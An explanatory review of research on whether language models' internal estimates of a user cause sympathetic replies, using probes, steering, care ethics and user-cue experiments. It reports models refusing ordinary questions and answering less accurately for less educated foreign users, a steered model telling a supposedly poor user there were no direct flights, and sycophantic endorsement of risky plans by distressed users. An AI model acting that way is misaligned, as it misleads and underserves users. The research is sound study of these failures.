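# Internal representations of the user and caring responses in language models

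## The question and the basic tools for looking inside a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. As a model processes a conversation, it computes patterns of numbers that carry information about the user, which researchers call user representations or user models. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, extracted estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly available model. Chat assistants also write replies that sound concerned for the user. It is an open question whether user representations cause these replies and, if they do, whether they steer the replies toward the user's good or only help the model predict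 the user.

If a user wrote, "I lost my job today. Should I put my redundancy pay into this coin?", most current assistants would probably answer with sympathy and advise against the purchase. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) sent two similar messages to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic. In one, the user had lost a job without warning after fifteen years, and the reply began by calling this a rough situation. In the other, the user had put an entire retirement fund into a cryptocurrency on a coworker's tip, and the reply began with concern about the decision.

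Different processes could produce that same reply. The model might rely only on word patterns from its training text, where condolences tend to follow "I lost my job" and warnings tend to follow plans to put savings into a coin. It would then need no estimate of this particular person. Or it might estimate that the user is distressed and soften its tone as a result. Or the estimate might shape the advice as well. Someone who is upset and has just lost an income is more likely to buy rashly and less able to absorb a loss, and the model might urge delay for that reason.

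A reply to this message could also track the user's feelings, what the user would approve of, or what would benefit the user. The user feels distress, perhaps mixed with hope about the coin, and might approve most of a reply that says yes, but would almost certainly benefit from keeping the money. A reply that tracked only the feelings could be very tender and still encourage the purchase.

### From text to activations

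Software first cuts the message into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. In LLaMa2Chat-13B each vector holds 5,120 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and the survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, sets out what a layer does to them. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector on its own. Both blocks add their output to the vector that was already there, so that, leaving out some rescaling steps,

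x(next layer) = x + attention(x) + feed-forward(x + attention(x)).

The residual stream is this running sum, a vector at each token that every layer reads from and adds to. "Activations" are all the numbers the model computes at each token and layer, including the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

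Attention carries information forward, so the vector at the word "coin" can reflect the lost job. Sofroniew and colleagues showed this effect with two messages about a marriage. In one, things had been "really hard" lately, and in the other "really good", but both continued with the same sentence about a big anniversary party. On the shared words, the activation of a pattern associated with happiness hardly differed between the messages in the early layers but did differ in the late layers, and the gap was very pronounced at the last token before the reply. Researchers looking for an estimate of the user's state therefore have to choose a layer and a token, and not finding it in one place does not rule it out in another.

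### Why predicting text rewards modelling the writer

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a model on an enormous body of text to assign a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far. The text isn't labeled with who wrote a passage or how the writer felt, but inferring these facts improves the predictions. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example that an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes the same argument about web forums, where continuing a thread well requires simulating the participants' goals and temperaments as well as their style.

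In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) split this idea into two claims. While predicting text, a model sometimes infers a partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced it, and that representation then drives what the model generates. To demonstrate both claims on a small scale, he invented an encyclopedia in which each article has a single, unnamed writer. A third of the writers believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both sets, even though they contradict each other. Andreas trained a small network, of an older design than those behind today's assistants, on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each. Articles by writers in the first two groups don't contradict themselves, so inferring the writer's type halfway through an article makes the rest easier to predict. A simple classifier recovered the writer's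 type from the network's activations at the fifth token for 98% of new articles. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type of writer, it generated that type's propositions 89% of the time.

That world is tidier than real text. But Andreas also recounts a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Although the network never received star ratings, one of its 4,096 units came to track whether a reviewer was pleased. The unit predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Setting it to its highest or lowest value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote.

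Both experiments concern the writer whose text the network is continuing. In a chat, the user writes one side and the model produces the other, so a representation of the user is useful for prediction only if it helps predict someone else's words. It should help, since people answer a frightened person differently from a cheerful one, though not always kindly. On a forum where promoters of a cryptocurrency reply to anxious newcomers, for example, a network that detects the anxiety will better predict the next post, which may be a sales pitch. Pretraining therefore gives a model a reason to represent the user's state, but no reason to use that representation for the user's benefit.

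The second stage, post-training, makes the model helpful. Developers train it further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting its parameters so that the Assistant's replies fit their preferences. Marks and colleagues propose that the model is still fundamentally a text predictor, and that post-training refines one of the many characters it can simulate. They are unsure how fully this explains an assistant's behavior. If it is roughly right, the sympathy in a reply to the redundancy message comes largely from human sympathy in the pretraining text, which post-training selected and refined. One reason to expect this, according to Anthropic, is that developers cannot specify how the model should act in every situation, so it may fall back on the human patterns it has already learned.

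Because post-training rewards replies, a warm and cautious answer gets the same reward whether the model produced it from word patterns or from an estimate of the user's distress. So knowing how developers trained an assistant is not enough to determine how it produces sympathetic replies. To find out, researchers have to look at its activations.

### Reading activations with a probe, changing them by steering

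A linear probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one for distress, a researcher gathers messages from distressed and calm people, runs each through the model, and records the residual stream vector x at a chosen layer and token. The researcher then fits one weight for each number in x, so that the weighted sum comes out high for the distressed messages and low for the calm ones:

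score = σ(w · x)

Here w · x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 that can represent a probability. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends on how far x lies along it. Chen and colleagues trained one probe of this form for each category, such as "child" against every other age group, without changing the model.

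The correct answer for the probe has to be chosen carefully. Someone could calmly type the redundancy message just to see what the assistant does. If the model still computes "distressed", that mistaken inference could shape the reply. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, therefore trained their probes to predict the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, because they wanted to find what the model believes about the user, whether or not it is true.

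High probe accuracy can also mislead. A classifier can guess how a user feels from the words "I lost my job", so a probe has to beat a text baseline, a classifier that sees only the words, to show that the model's activations add information beyond the text. And information can be present in the activations without affecting the output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on a model's final layer to predict the right answer in trials where the model had picked the wrong one. The probe reached 73.9% accuracy, 37 times chance.

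Steering tests for an effect directly. While the model generates its reply, software replaces the activation x at chosen layers with

x + N·v

where v is a direction and N sets how hard to push along it. One common recipe for v, which Zhang and colleagues describe, is to average the activations over examples that have some property, average them again over examples that lack it, and subtract. The weights of a probe can also serve. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) explains the reasoning for emotions: a probe that separates two of them has found a direction along which they differ, so pushing activations that way should move the text toward one of them. With a distress direction in hand, a researcher could subtract it while the model answers the redundancy message. If the reply turned brisk although the message had not changed by a letter, the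 distress estimate, or something tangled up with it, had been contributing to the tone.

Steering also needs controls, because almost any push disturbs a model somewhat. When Holmov and colleagues pushed Qwen3-8B, another open model, along random directions, 27% of its answers to questions about the user flipped. A meaningful direction has to have a clearly larger effect than that. A direction that a probe can read may also have little effect when used for steering. In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) found directions for expressed empathy that a probe could read in three models. Replies to emotional messages normally score higher for warmth than replies to neutral ones. Adding the direction for emotional warmth closed about 26% of that gap in the most responsive model and about 4% in the least responsive.

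### The chain from message to reply

If an estimate of the user's state produces caring replies, the message must affect the user representation, which affects the reply representation, which in turn affects the reply. The reply representation is a pattern in the activations that carries the tone or emotion of the answer the model is about to give. The two representations can differ, even though a sad message usually gets a sombre answer. Sofroniew and colleagues chose eight messages for which the two should differ, and measured emotion patterns at the end of the user's text and again at the last token before the answer. The two sets of measurements correlated only weakly (r = 0.11).

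For a language model's internal representations to help the user, the model must encode the user's state, use that encoding in its response, and use it in a way that benefits the user.

A probe that beats its text baseline supports the claim that the model encodes the user's state. But even if the probe read distress off the redundancy message perfectly, the model's sympathy might come from something else. One possible source is a warmth that the model prepares for everyone, which would make it warm to a person who has lost a job without using any estimate of how that person feels. In all eight of those test messages, a pattern for "loving" rose just before the answer, even when the message was a remark about 3,000-year-old honey or a complaint about a boring sales report.

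Researchers can test whether a model uses the encoding by editing it and checking whether the reply changes. Holmov and colleagues edited a model's representation of what the user intended, left a harmful request word for word the same, and changed whether the model refused. Showing that the message normally affects the reply through the user representation, rather than by another route, requires a further test for mediation. A model may also use an encoding badly. In one trial by Chen and colleagues, the assistant was asked about transport to Hawaii and at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set its representation of the user to low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. This misinformed the user, when a comparison of fares could have helped someone short of money.

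The arguments from text prediction also don't address whether a model uses its representation of the user for the user's good. Andreas's two claims correspond to encoding and use, and neither concerns what would be good for the writer. A model could use an estimate of the user's distress to console them in its reply to the redundancy message, then agree that the coin sounds promising. Steering that makes replies gentler would not show whether the estimate was being used for the user's good. To test that, researchers would need messages for which the most comforting reply, the reply the user would most approve of and the most beneficial reply differ. They would also need a measure of benefit other than the user's satisfaction with the answer, and an account of care, because a reply can do a person good by accident.

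## What a caring response requires

A reply that benefits someone by accident is helpful but not caring. Psychologists distinguish the two by motive. *Empathy and altruism* (Batson, Ahmad and Lishner, 2009) uses "helping" for behavior that benefits someone else, and "altruism" for a motive whose ultimate goal is to increase the other person's welfare. If a model advises a user who has just lost a job not to put their redundancy pay into a cryptocurrency, the advice is helpful, but whether it is caring depends on what produced it. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what that must be, and in particular whether it must include an estimate of how the other person feels.

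### Wanting someone's good for that person's sake

Darwall (2002) argues in *Welfare and Rational Care* that when we care for a person, we want his good both for its own sake and for *his* sake. He explains the difference using John Stuart Mill's account of how people come to love money. They associate it for so long with the things it buys that they end up wanting it even when it buys nothing. Someone could come to want another person's welfare by a similar association, or on a whim, and have no concern for the person. Such a person would feel frustrated if things went badly for the other, whereas someone who cared would feel sad on the other's behalf and would notice things that a bare desire for the other's welfare would not bring to mind.

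Darwall then defines what is good for you as what it would be rational to want for you, insofar as one cares about you. This can differ from what you value. A depressed man may agree that an evening with friends would be better for him than staying in bed, but ask why that matters, since he thinks he is not worth caring for. Darwall thinks the man is mistaken but not contradicting himself, as he would be if his good were simply whatever he valued. Darwall also uses this case to distinguish empathy, in which we imagine how worthless the man feels, from sympathy, in which we see him as someone who cares for him would, so that he and his welfare seem important. Empathy with the user who has lost a job might make the coin look like a way out, while sympathy would let us see a person who cannot afford to lose the money.

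Caring about people seems to mean wanting what is good for them, so the definition may look circular. Darwall replies that he does not need to define care, because he can point to it as a psychological state that normal human beings have and that we already use in explanations. For example, we say that a man wants what is good for a friend because he cares about her, not the reverse.

*Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) sets out the rival view, on which getting what they want is what is good in itself for people, and satisfying a stronger desire benefits them more. Even a desire theorist can say that a reply endorsing the coin would harm the user, who presumably wants to pay next month's rent much more than they want an assistant to agree with them. The theories differ on someone who really would rather have the gamble than the security. Few users who send that message on the day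 they lose a job are likely to prefer that, so the choice of theory makes little difference for most of this topic.

Darwall also distinguishes care from respect. A toddler's dislike of broccoli matters to a parent only as a sign of what will be unpleasant for the child, but a grown child's wishes matter in themselves. A parent who considers only what is good for the grown child is paternalistic. An assistant that warned against the coin and then refused to explain how people buy one might care about the user but still treat them like a toddler.

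### Testing for the motive in people

*Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (Batson, 2009) summarizes 35 years of work by the psychologist Daniel Batson and others testing whether people ever have an altruistic motive. Batson's hypothesis is that empathic concern, which includes sympathy, compassion and tenderness for someone in need, produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. The amount people help cannot settle the question, because people also help for selfish reasons. For example, *The Role of Dispositional Empathy and Social Evaluation* (Archer, Diaz-Loving and colleagues, 1981) proposed that expecting to be judged by others plays a part when empathy leads to helping. Experimenters therefore remove a selfish reason and see whether people still help. In one later study, subjects believed that nobody, including the person in need, would learn if they declined.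 Those who reported more empathy still offered more help.

In *Empathy and Helping*, Sibicky and colleagues (1995) presented 84 people with someone in immediate distress, after telling them either to observe the situation or to imagine the other person's feelings. Helping would benefit the person in the short term, but in the condition given to half of the subjects, it also risked harming that person later. In that half, Batson reports, the subjects who had come to feel concern helped less. If their concern had only been a wish to stop visible distress, or to feel like a kind person, it should have made them help more. *The psychology of altruism*, an article published by the British Psychological Society, concludes that altruism alone does not move people to give help that looks unnecessary, insufficient or counter-productive. The sample was small, but the experiment is relevant to the redundancy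 message, where the most soothing answer also differs from the most beneficial one.

Researchers disagree about how much the experiments as a whole prove. In their 1998 book *Unto Others*, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson counted people as psychological altruists if they at least sometimes want others to fare well for no further reason. They argued that new selfish explanations could still account for the data. Batson replied in an article also titled *Unto Others* (2000) that the experiments had already ruled out the explanations they offered. He concedes a more general limit, the "open set" problem. Nobody can be certain of having thought of every rival motive, so the conclusion has to stay provisional, though he thinks new plausible rivals become less likely as the evidence grows more varied. Experiments on the outputs of language models have the same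 limit.

### Attention to the particular person, and help that would survive a change

Noddings (1984), in *Caring*, starts from what caring is like for the person who does it. For her, the essential part is to grasp the other's reality and feel what the other feels as nearly as possible. She calls this attention "engrossment". It leads to a shift of motive, in which the carer's energy goes to the other person's needs as if they were her own. In *Care Ethics, Caregiving and Global Caring*, which uses Noddings's terms, the carer first puts her own projects aside for a while, then detects through open attention what the other is going through, and is finally moved to respond.

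Noddings's example of inadequate care is a Mr. Smith, who pays for his elderly mother's nursing home but never visits, writes or calls. If he defends himself by pointing out that he pays the bills, she concludes that he is interested in fairness and in getting credit for caring. She adds that we hesitate to say people care if they act routinely by a fixed rule. In another example, a teacher who loves mathematics tries to make a student who hates it love it too. The aim is kind, and research links such motivation to achievement. But the teacher has not asked what it would be like to hate mathematics, and so has turned the student into an object of study and manipulation. Noddings later described a carer's attention as receptive and "not merely diagnostic".

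Philip Pettit's *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) looks instead at what the helper would do if circumstances were different. Pettit holds that to give you friendship, a person must be attentive to your needs robustly and not just by accident. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, each "rich" good robustly provides a "thin" one, as friendship provides favor and honesty provides truth-telling. Someone who tells the truth only when it suits him is not honest, even when everything he says is true. By the same reasoning, an assistant's warning about the coin would count as care only if the assistant would also have given it had the user been cheerful or begged for a yes.

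*Consequentialism and Robust Goods* (2019) objects that Pettit's moral theory implies very implausible judgments about value. The objection concerns how much robust goods add to the value of an outcome. It does not affect the narrower idea that we cannot tell a caring helper from a lucky one by looking at a single occasion. That idea is more useful here because researchers cannot rely on a model's account of its motive, but they can change the circumstances and look at the next reply.

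### Whether care needs an estimate of the other's state

The argument that a caring response requires an internal representation of the user is that help has to fit the person, so it must depend somehow on that person's condition. Noddings imagines paying a poor family's back rent and buying their food, cheerfully and in person. If the husband and wife want to be independent, and the gifts weaken that wish, she is not sure whether she is helping or hindering. Similarly, when someone who has been made redundant asks about investing in a crypto coin, the right advice depends on whether they have two years of savings or none. If they are panicking, they may need to hear "not today" before any talk of risk.

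Much help, however, doesn't depend on estimating how someone feels. Mr. Smith's payments, for example, keep his mother housed. An assistant could follow the rule "tell anyone who has just lost a job to wait a month before investing", which would leave most users better off and can't misjudge anyone's mood. A model could also be warm to everybody without making any such estimate.

The rule even meets one half of Pettit's standard, since it still helps if the user's feelings change or the user hopes to hear something different. It fails when there is a change in what would help. For example, if the user's employer will match any redundancy pay that goes into the pension scheme by Friday, waiting a month costs the user money, but the rule still advises it. So a model can help in the ordinary case without an estimate of the person, but it needs one to keep its help suitable as circumstances change.

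Batson and Noddings disagree about what the estimate has to be about. For Batson, empathic concern comes from perceiving that another person is in need and valuing that person's welfare, and does not require sharing their feelings. He points out that we can feel concern for an unconscious accident victim, who feels nothing we could share, and for a friend who tells us she has just lost her job, without feeling as she does. The primatologist Frans de Waal, commenting on Batson's essay, is closer to Noddings. He thinks the other's situation becomes partly our own and resonates in us, so that the line between self and other hardly matters.

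Batson's examples are hard to answer, at least for the claim that shared feeling is *necessary*. If he is right, care requires a representation of need. An estimate of the user's feelings is then useful evidence about need, sometimes the most important evidence. But a model could recognize from "lost my job" and "redundancy pay" that a person cannot afford a loss, and act on that, without computing anything about distress. A researcher who looked for a distress representation and found none could therefore be wrong to conclude that the model's caution was mere habit.

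### Whether such an estimate is enough

Psychologists call the ability to work out another person's thoughts and feelings cognitive empathy, and people can have it without caring about the other person. De Waal says the fraudster Bernard Madoff had all the cognitive parts of empathy but no interest in other people, and used his understanding of what they wanted to exploit them. Batson gives the example of a skilled chess player or negotiator, who imagines an opponent's position in order to thwart it. He also describes people who imagine themselves in someone else's place, decide they would have behaved better, and condemn that person.

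A swindler selling the coin would read the redundancy message carefully. He would see the user's shock, sudden need for income and wish for good news, and he would probably offer sympathy first. His estimate of the user could be identical to a good friend's, and the two would then differ only in how they used it.

Shared feeling doesn't guarantee concern either. The psychologist Eric Stocks, also commenting on Batson's essay, reports that people who imagine themselves in a victim's place typically come to feel some version of what the victim feels. If the feeling is unpleasant, it leads them to help only if they have no easier way to get rid of it. Batson warns that people can become so wrapped up in their own reaction that they lose sight of the other person. A reply to the redundancy message that made this mistake would be full of distress but never address the money.

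One of Batson's experiments is relevant to the second ingredient, valuing the person. He and his colleagues had undergraduate women read a newspaper article about a volunteer helping "Kayla" with rehabilitation exercises after a badly broken leg. The versions differed only in whether Kayla was a 20-year-old student, a 3-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy. On a scale from 1 to 7, the women reported concern of 4.25 for the student, 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy, although they rated the student as the most similar to themselves. They may have thought a child or a puppy needier, so perceived need may have varied slightly. But the ranking is difficult to explain if concern simply follows from noticing that someone is hurt. Batson's explanation is that concern grows out of parental care, and so is felt most readily for whatever resembles one's young.

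Even a probe that read a user's distress from a language model's internal representations with perfect accuracy would be evidence for at most one of Batson's two conditions. The other concerns how the model uses that information.

### Whether a machine can care at all

Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather have argued that there are obstacles in principle to empathic AI in health care. Noddings was not writing about machines, but her account strongly supports this kind of objection. In *Caring*, she describes taking the other into oneself and seeing and feeling with him. She writes that feeling is not all there is to caring, but that it is "essentially involved". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, the tradition that grew from her work and Carol Gilligan's stresses emotion and the body as well as motivation. If caring requires a feeling body,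 a program without one cannot care, however fitting its words are.

According to the functional reply, care is a state defined by what causes it, what it leads the carer to notice and do, and how it adjusts when the other person's situation changes. Batson's account of motives fits this reply. He describes a goal-directed motive as a force that works to close the gap between the present state of things and a valued one, and he treats thoughts and feelings as possible causes of the motive, not parts of it. In principle, then, a system without feelings could have the motive. Even Noddings offers the reply some support. She says that emotional feeling does not completely characterize engrossment, and that one may care only momentarily for a stranger in need, so the shortness of a chat would not rule out care.

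A defender of Noddings can object that a functionalist account of care is far too broad if it requires only closing the gap between a present state and a set one, since a thermostat does that and nobody thinks it cares about the people in the room. The functionalist therefore has to require a state that represents the particular person, tracks what would benefit them over a wide range of circumstances, and redirects attention as well as action. Darwall describes care as a complex of emotions, sensitivities and dispositions to attend, which is a good list of what the state would have to do. The complex includes sadness on another's behalf, which functionalists and their critics will interpret differently.

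The underlying disagreement is about what the word "care" refers to. Darwall holds that it refers to a natural psychological kind, a mechanism that normal human beings have. If so, a model with a different mechanism does not care, whatever it does. A model might care if the word instead refers to any state that plays the same part in explaining behavior. Experiments on language models won't settle this disagreement, but they can test whether the functional conditions hold. On either view, it is worth knowing whether an assistant's estimate of a user steers its advice toward the user's good or toward something else.

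### Four hypotheses about the reply

The accounts above suggest four ways in which a model might arrive at a sympathetic reply.

According to the first hypothesis, the wording hypothesis, learned word patterns alone produce both the sympathy and the warning, and no internal representation of this particular user contributes to either. The closest human parallel is Mr. Smith's standing payment.

Under the state hypothesis, the model estimates the user's current state and adjusts its reply to match, with a gentler tone for distress and a more cheerful one for good news. Whether the coin is a sensible purchase does not affect the reply.

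The approval hypothesis is that the model predicts how the user would receive different replies and gives the one the user would like best. Researchers call this sycophancy when it makes the reply less accurate or worse for the user. The hypothesis corresponds to the rival explanation Archer and colleagues raised for people, with the user as the judge.

Under the benefit hypothesis, the model estimates what would benefit the user and replies accordingly. The user's feelings and wishes matter because they are evidence about what would help and because comfort is itself a benefit, but they do not determine the reply on their own.

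The last two hypotheses have the same form. Write u for everything that the model has estimated about the user, r for a possible reply, A(r, u) for the approval that r would win, and B(r, u) for the good it would do. Then the approval hypothesis is that the model acts as if it chose

the r that makes A(r, u) largest,

and the benefit hypothesis is that it acts as if it chose

the r that makes B(r, u) largest.

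The same u goes into both, as it would into the swindler's calculation of his profit, so finding u inside a model doesn't settle which of the two applies. The phrase "as if" is needed because a model need not compare replies one by one. Training could have built the preference into a single pass through the layers.

To separate the hypotheses, a researcher has to change one thing at a time. Suppose that in earlier messages the user has seemed shaken and has let slip that they hope the assistant will say yes. They have also pasted in the coin's terms without reading them, and the terms describe a new cryptocurrency with no guarantee. The last message is always the same: "I lost my job today. Should I put my redundancy pay into this coin?" The approval hypothesis predicts encouragement. The wording and benefit hypotheses both predict sympathy and a warning, so a sensible answer in this one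 conversation does little to separate them. The state hypothesis predicts sympathy but doesn't predict what the model will advise. The table gives the predictions when the researcher alters the conversation.

| What changes | Wording | State | Approval | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (shaken user, hopes for a yes, risky coin) | Sympathy and a warning | Sympathy; advice open | Encouragement to buy | Sympathy and a warning |
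| State: the user had wanted to leave for a year and is relieved | Same sympathy, same warning | Lighter tone, no condolences | Still encouragement | Less comfort, same warning |
| Wishes: the user hopes that someone will talk them out of it | No change | No change | Switches to a warning | Same warning |
| Facts: by its terms the "coin" is an insured savings account open to withdrawals at any time | Still warns | No change | Still encouragement | Switches to calling it a safe place for the money |
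| Phrasing only: "They've let me go. Does the payout belong in this token?" | Sympathy or warning may weaken | No change | No change | No change |

The row on facts comes closest to what Sibicky and colleagues did with people. Only what would help the user changes, while the user's distress and hope stay the same, so if the reply changes too, the model is responding to something other than the user's mood or wishes. The row on wishes tests for sycophancy. A model that passes one of these tests may fail the other, so Pettit's standard of robustness requires both.

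It is difficult to change the user's state, wishes or good without affecting the others. A relieved person is less likely to buy rashly, so relief slightly changes what is good for them, and a benefit-following reply could reasonably warn them less strongly. Changing the user's wishes is a bigger problem on Heathwood's theory, in which a person's desires make up their good. The researcher should therefore vary only which answer the user hopes to hear, not what they want from life, such as keeping the flat. The user must also not have read the terms of the savings account, because learning that the money is safe would calm them and change their state along with the facts.

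Different parts of one reply may also fit different hypotheses. The tone could depend on the user's state and the advice on what would win approval, as in "I'm so sorry, that must have been a shock, and yes, the coin sounds like a fresh start". Or the tone could depend on the user's state and the advice on what is good for the user. Anyone scoring replies needs to score warmth and advice separately, because a single rating for "caring" would give the first kind of reply much of the credit that the second deserves.

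The wording hypothesis is the hardest to rule out from replies alone. A model receives only text, so every change in the table changes the words it reads, and the new words could have produced the new reply by association. If the conversation mentions an insured savings account, reassuring replies may simply be what usually follows. Unusual combinations make this explanation less plausible, since training text can't contain many savings accounts called "coin". Editing the activations is a stronger test because the message stays the same. If the wording hypothesis is right, an edit that changes only the model's estimate of the user would leave the reply unchanged.

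## Experiments that change the user and watch the reply

The simplest way to test whether a model adjusts its replies to its user is to send it the same request with different cues about who is asking, then compare the replies. Outside researchers can do this even with commercial models whose activations they cannot see. If the replies differ by more than chance would explain, the cues caused the difference, and researchers can then ask whether the change was good for the user.

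### Who the user appears to be

A model can respond to a user's background only if the text reveals it, and a short text reveals a lot. *Language Models Model Us*, an online research post from 2024, describes a test in which GPT-3.5-turbo guessed facts about people from about 300 words that each had written for a dating site. It got gender right 86% of the time, against 50% for a baseline that used only how common each answer was. It scored 79% against 56% on college education, and 82% against 60% on ethnicity. It did worse than the baseline on sexual orientation and about the same on age. However, the researchers asked for these guesses, and a model that can guess a writer's gender on request does not necessarily do so while answering a question about a rash.

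In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether a user's earlier conversation affects a model's answers. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, and had Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answer the same set of questions after each one. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, starting salaries and politically charged facts, and the right answer never depended on who was asking. In some of these areas, the answers differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions.

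These effects are smaller than they sound. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers compared the probability of "Yes", which can shift without changing the answer most people would get. They also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where the effect of a small intervention is easiest to see. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. Still, some of the shifts could do harm. Given the same symptoms, the models were less likely to advise older users to see a doctor, although a physician had checked that the right advice was the same for everyone.

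The cause of these shifts is hard to identify because whole conversations differed between groups. Older and younger people may have talked to the chatbots about different things, and some users may have stated their age or ethnicity outright.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, controlled the cue more tightly. They put a short biography of the user before each of 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions, and tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B, which newer models have since replaced. Their cleanest comparison used two biographies with very similar wording and the same hobbies but different levels of education. Claude Opus answered 94.8% of the science questions correctly for an educated Iranian and 69.3% for a less educated one. For an educated American and a less educated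 one, the figures were 94.1% and 91.7%.

The other models did not follow this pattern. GPT-4 showed no significant difference in the same comparison. Llama 3 did worse on the science questions with every biography, including the educated American's, so an estimate of low education can't explain its drop. On the misconception questions, it did better with the less educated Iranian's biography (50.1%) than with no biography (44.1%).

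Claude Opus also refused less educated foreign users more often, declining 10.9% of their questions across the experiments, against 3.6% when there was no biography. Asked which bombs release more of their energy as heat, it answered "nuclear" without a biography, but told a less educated Russian that it was not comfortable discussing weapons and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. The researchers read the refusals and judged 43.7% of those to less educated users condescending or mocking. Some refusals sounded considerate, such as one in which the model said it did not want to guess and possibly mislead someone from a small village. This resembles the Hawaii case, in which a model gave worse information to a user it took to be poor.

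One biography described "Jimmy" from Texas, who fixed old cars, whittled wood and hadn't had much schooling. When a user with this biography asked a biology question, Claude Opus replied in dialect that it had never heard of these fancy terms and that its own expertise was in car repair and whittling. It appears to have continued the text as Jimmy instead of answering him. We might expect this from a text predictor that has inferred a great deal about the writer and uses it to predict what he would say next. The reply didn't help Jimmy, even if the inference was accurate. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies, most of which a language model wrote, may exaggerate stereotypes, so the size of the effect on real users is uncertain.

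### When the user is in distress

Schooling and nationality are lasting attributes, but for caring responses we are more interested in the user's current state. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) varies this state by adding one emotional sentence of five to eight words to an unchanged question. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses longer conversations that are similar to the redundancy example.

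Their simulated users wanted to leave a stable job on weak evidence. One was a 29-year-old office worker who earned about $75 a month from essays, had six months of savings, and planned to write full time. Each user announced the plan, asked "Good choice, right?" and later pushed back against any doubts. The researchers presented the same facts in three ways:

- In the cold condition, all the facts arrived in a single message.
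- In the neutral condition, they arrived over several messages.
- In the distress condition, they arrived over several messages that also expressed burnout, loneliness or desperation.

The experiment ran three stories under three conditions on six commercial models, with six repetitions of each combination, for a total of 324 conversations. Another model then scored how strongly the replies endorsed the plan on a scale from 0 to 100.

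The average was 12.2 in the cold condition, 18.6 in the neutral condition and 31.5 in the distress condition. Distress added 12.9 points over the neutral condition, about half a standard deviation (d = 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.1 to 19.7 points). Spreading the facts over several messages made no significant difference. Five of the six models endorsed the plan more strongly when the user was distressed, with increases ranging from 10.4 points (GPT-5.4-mini) to 22.6 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 10.1 to 6.9, a change that could easily be chance, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company, rose by 14.8. Each model had only 18 conversations per condition, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the overall effect.

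Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the replies and was also one of the six models being scored. But rescoring all the replies with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave nearly the same effect (13.9 points), and two human coders ranked a sample of 72 replies in a similar order.

I would worry more about what the score measures.

The sycophancy score adds up eight items, each worth 0 to 4 points, and rescales the total to 100. Four items reward encouragement, optimism, praise and a supportive tone, and the other four take points away for warnings. Moving one item from its lowest to its highest value adds 12.5 points to the rescaled score, almost as much as the whole effect of distress. A model that spoke more kindly to distressed users would therefore score as more sycophantic even if it warned them just as firmly. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 68.1, scored above the middle of the scale for distressed users.

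The distress condition also changed more than the user's feelings. In that condition, the would-be writer says, "I can only breathe when I write," which expresses distress but also shows how badly the user wants the plan to work. A model could become more encouraging by tracking either the user's feelings or the user's wishes.

Questions with a fixed answer avoid part of this problem, because the correct answer doesn't depend on the user's mood. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, added statements such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately" to questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Before they were trained to be warm, the five models were nearly as accurate for sad users as for others. The largest drop was 1.3 percentage points, according to the preprint, Ibrahim,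 Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. So ordinary models may change their advice for a distressed user while still answering factual questions about as accurately. But the two studies used different models, and the advice study measured tone as well as content.

Emotional language can also cause errors when it isn't about the user. *TEMPER* (2026) rewrote math problems in emotional terms. In one problem, a person who originally bought three large bags of candy instead "snagged 3 gigantic bags", and Llama-3.1-8B then calculated the contents of only one bag. There was no sad or excited user to respond to, so at least some effects of emotional wording don't require the model to estimate the user's state.

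### Training for warmth

Ibrahim and colleagues then tested the effect of making models warmer. They took 1,617 real conversations, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound like a close and supportive friend while keeping the facts the same. They then fine-tuned the five models on the rewritten replies. On questions with no added statement, the warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average than the original models'. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rate grew to 11.9 points.

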